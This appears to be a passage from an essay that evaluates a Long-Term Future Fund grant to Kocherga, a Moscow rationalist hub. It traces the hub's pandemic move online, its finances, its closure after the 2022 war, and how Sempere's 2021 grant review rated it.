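The Fund still faced these problems in 2023. In the report by Bergal and colleagues, the fund manager Caleb Parikh explained a grant of $72,827 to Conjecture, an AI safety company, for a two-day workshop in Japan. About half of the roughly 40 guests were to be AI researchers, and the other half alignment researchers from the United States and Britain. Parikh knew of very little AI safety outreach to strong academic communities in Asia and wanted more, but he found the Japanese guests hard to assess because he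 did not know the Japanese AI scene. He could see that they were generally senior, with posts at universities and technology companies, and he trusted Conjecture to run the event well, though he had concerns about its chief executive. Habryka had no comparable list of credentials for the people who came to Kocherga.

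## What happened to Kocherga after the grant?

Kocherga stayed in its basement for about a year after the grant, moved online during the pandemic, and did little after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Most of what is known about those years comes from two short accounts by Matyuhin. He provided the first for Sempere's 2021 review of the Fund's grants and posted the second on LessWrong after Kocherga shut down.

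### From the basement to Zoom

Matyuhin told Sempere that the grant had kept Kocherga running until 2020. In mid-2021, Kocherga was described as having "moved everything to Zoom a year ago", so the move happened in roughly the spring or summer of 2020, a little over a year after the Fund announced its recommendations.

Neither man published a breakdown of how Kocherga spent the money. If Kocherga had spent all $50,000 by the time it moved, it used $3,500 to $4,000 of the grant a month, compared with losses of $1,000 to $3,000 a month in 2018. The difference could be due to new staff, or to having no customers in the spring while still owing rent.

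The venue itself closed during the pandemic, though Matyuhin did not say in which month. A business that charged people to sit together in a stuffy basement was vulnerable to the pandemic, but he did not say whether he gave up the lease for lack of customers or the landlord finally sold the building.

In 2021 Kocherga was holding 8 to 12 online events a week, as many as in 2018, with about 100 to 120 registrations. It had also run some paid rationality trainings. Attendance is harder to compare, because some people who register for online events don't turn up, and the 1,000 monthly visits in 2018 included people who came to work on their laptops. The closest earlier figure is roughly 100 attendees a week, which Habryka gave in the Long-Term Future Fund's recommendations. On that measure, Kocherga was about the same size online as when it received the grant.

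Sempere also reported, again from Matyuhin's account, that Kocherga became financially independent after 2020. Matyuhin had expected this for years, but losing the venue may have made it possible. In the figures he published in *Rationalist Community Hub in Moscow*, rent, cleaning, refreshments and repairs came to $5,100 a month, and charges for time brought in $5,000 to $5,500. The time charges covered little beyond those expenses, so wages, taxes and Matyuhin's own living costs had to come from workshops or his savings. Without the venue, Kocherga lost the time charges but no longer had to pay for rooms or receptionists. If workshops still brought in $1,500 to $3,500 a month online, that would have covered his living costs of $1,000 and left something for taxes and paid help.

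The Fund had paid for an "offline community hub" that, according to the application, would eventually support itself. Kocherga seems to have broken even only after it stopped being an offline hub.

### The end of the project

When a reader of the 2018 report asked whether Kocherga was still active, Matyuhin replied, "Nope." He said it had continued online for two years "in various forms", but he left Russia after the war started and the project had been "mostly dead since then". The team had shut down the last chats and archived the website a few months before his reply. He was probably writing in 2024 or 2025, since the earlier comments date from 2018 and the reader noted that the last one was six years old. The exchange appears on LessWrong in *All of Slava Matyukhin's Comments + Replies*, which uses the other spelling of his surname.

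In 2018 Matyuhin had listed a "high bus factor" among Kocherga's successes, meaning that it would take the loss of many people to stop it. This was a fair description of the events, many of which other people ran, but less true of the organisation, which depended on him as owner, programmer and main funder. Kocherga lasted about two years without its building but did little once he had left the country.

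His departure may not have been the main cause. The war disrupted life for everyone involved, and he did not say how many other organisers emigrated or whether those who stayed tried to continue. Meetings on Zoom did not require him to be in Moscow, which suggests that his move was not the only cause.

### Sempere's review

Sempere published his review on 16 June 2021, after the move to Zoom and before the war. It covered the Fund's rounds of November 2018 and April 2019, so every grantee had had about two years to produce results. Ozzie Gooen, who had received $70,000 in the April round, suggested the review. Sempere left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of perceived conflicts of interest, and rated the other 23.

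| Rating | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected (includes Kocherga) | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| **Total** | **23** | **$803,650** |

For most grantees, he briefly searched Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum, aiming for 80% of the value of a full evaluation in 20% of the time. He accepted that he often could not tell whether a grantee had produced nothing or had just not put its work online. For Kocherga he also had Matyuhin's answers to his questions, the 2018 report, Matyuhin's LessWrong profile and Kocherga's Russian website. The 2018 report was older than the grant, so he relied on the answers for what had happened since.

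In his brief remarks on Kocherga, Sempere reported that Matyuhin had been "feeling somewhat burnt out" but had become more optimistic about how much good Kocherga was doing from an effective altruist point of view. Sempere thought the case for its impact was much the same as three years earlier, and rated the grant "as successful as expected".

The meaning of that rating depends on which expectations it refers to, and Sempere had not defined the term in advance. A commenter asked whether he meant the Fund's expectations, his own at the time of the grant, or what one might expect from effective altruist donations in general. He agreed that this was tricky. Ideally he would have compared all the grants by the good they did per dollar, but he considered this impractical. He had instead asked whether each grant had achieved the purpose given in the Fund's rationale or, if the plan had changed,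 something of similar value.

Kocherga does not clearly pass that test. In June 2021 it still existed, which was the first goal in its application. It had also replaced its venue with a busy online programme, which could count as something of similar value. But Habryka supported the grant partly because he hoped talent and ideas would flow to groups abroad, and Sempere reported no sign that they had. Kocherga had also promised growth. If the case for it was about the same after two years and $50,000, the grant had kept it going without improving it, and "as expected" is a fair rating only for someone who expected no more than survival.

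It isn't clear whether Sempere counted the grant as a success. He put the overall success rate at 30 to 40% without showing how he calculated it. The top two groups contain 48% of the grants and 41% of the money. The top group alone makes up 35% of the 17 grants he had enough information to judge, and if he counted only that group as successes, Kocherga was not among them. He later told commenters that he would have liked more categories, and that one of the things he liked less about the review was that it left out the total value of each grant.

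Kocherga's rating is public only because Matyuhin was one of two grantees whose evaluations Sempere published. In *Measure is unceasing*, Sempere (2021) wrote that he had considered options ranging from releasing everything to releasing only the summary. He published the summary and the evaluations of Matyuhin, whose permission he had asked, and the video-maker Robert Miles, a fairly public figure, because this seemed least risky. He feared that a bad review would distress people who had taken a reasonable gamble, and that his judgements might be wrong. Both published evaluations were favourable, so readers had no negative one to compare with Kocherga's. A grantee is more likely to agree to the release of a good rating than a bad one.

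One of his general findings does fit Kocherga well. Grantees who had already done the kind of work they applied to do seemed to have done significantly better. This suggested to him a pattern in which people work unpaid, show that they can do the job, and get funding later, though he added that it had tradeoffs. Matyuhin, for example, had spent most of his Yandex bonus.

No other public evaluation of the grant seems to exist. Sempere was surprised that neither the Fund nor one of its large donors had already done a similar review. He also mentioned that grantees sent their own reviews to CEA, so Matyuhin may have reported privately on how he used the money.

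### The three plans

The application's first plan was to add two people to the team. There is no record that Matyuhin hired anyone with the grant. In 2018 he described himself as "juggling 3 or 4 different roles". His burnout suggests that he was still doing much of the work himself, though a year of running a community through the pandemic could also have caused it.

The second plan was the new community-building strategy. Events continued, but nothing shows that the working groups or the members' website ever started. Matyuhin was able to build such a site, since by 2018 he had made web pages that showed how many visitors were in the building, took room bookings and let visitors vote on which cookies to buy. If he did build it, the evidence would probably be in Russian, on a website that he has since archived.

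There is slightly more to go on for the third plan, which concerned the workshops. Kocherga's programme before the grant had been substantial:

- In 2017 it ran six workshops in Moscow and one in Saint Petersburg, along with a three-week course, three corporate workshops and a two-week programme at a summer camp.
- In the first eight months of 2018 it ran four workshops and two three-week courses, plus one course for executives and one corporate workshop.

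By comparison, the only record of the teaching after the grant is Matyuhin's phrase "some paid rationality trainings online", with no dates, prices or student numbers. The teaching therefore continued after Kocherga lost its venue. In 2018 Matyuhin had also hoped for an online rationality course, and these trainings may have partly fulfilled that hope. It is unknown whether Kocherga taught more people than before, or taught them better.

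All three plans were meant to make Kocherga a model for other cities, but no group is on record as having copied it. Within a year of the grant, the pandemic would have stopped almost anyone from opening a similar venue, so the lack of copies is weak evidence about whether the model could have worked. The pandemic is a weaker excuse for the working groups and the website, which did not need a room.

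### What remained

In his closing comment, Matyuhin wrote that he sometimes thought a final write-up would be nice but was "not sure it'll actually happen". One of his aims in 2018 had been to share Kocherga's experience with LessWrong's English-speaking readers, but the posts listed there under the name Matyukhin include no report on what Kocherga did with the money. His last post about Kocherga was the leaflet of February 2019, two months before the Fund announced the grant.

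The Russian translation site, which never belonged to Kocherga alone, outlived it. LessWrong.ru's *Новости LessWrong.com* (2026), a page of news from the English site, carried posts from 1 October 2026. The page is an automatic feed of untranslated English posts, so it shows that someone keeps the site running, but not that volunteers are still translating.

After the leaflet, Matyuhin's next post on LessWrong announced Squiggle Hub, a free platform for writing and sharing models in Squiggle, a programming language for calculating with uncertain estimates. He had left Russia and was contributing to a tool for the English-speaking community, which is close to what Habryka had hoped talented people from Moscow would do. He is the only clear example on record, and he gave the war, not the grant, as the background to his leaving.
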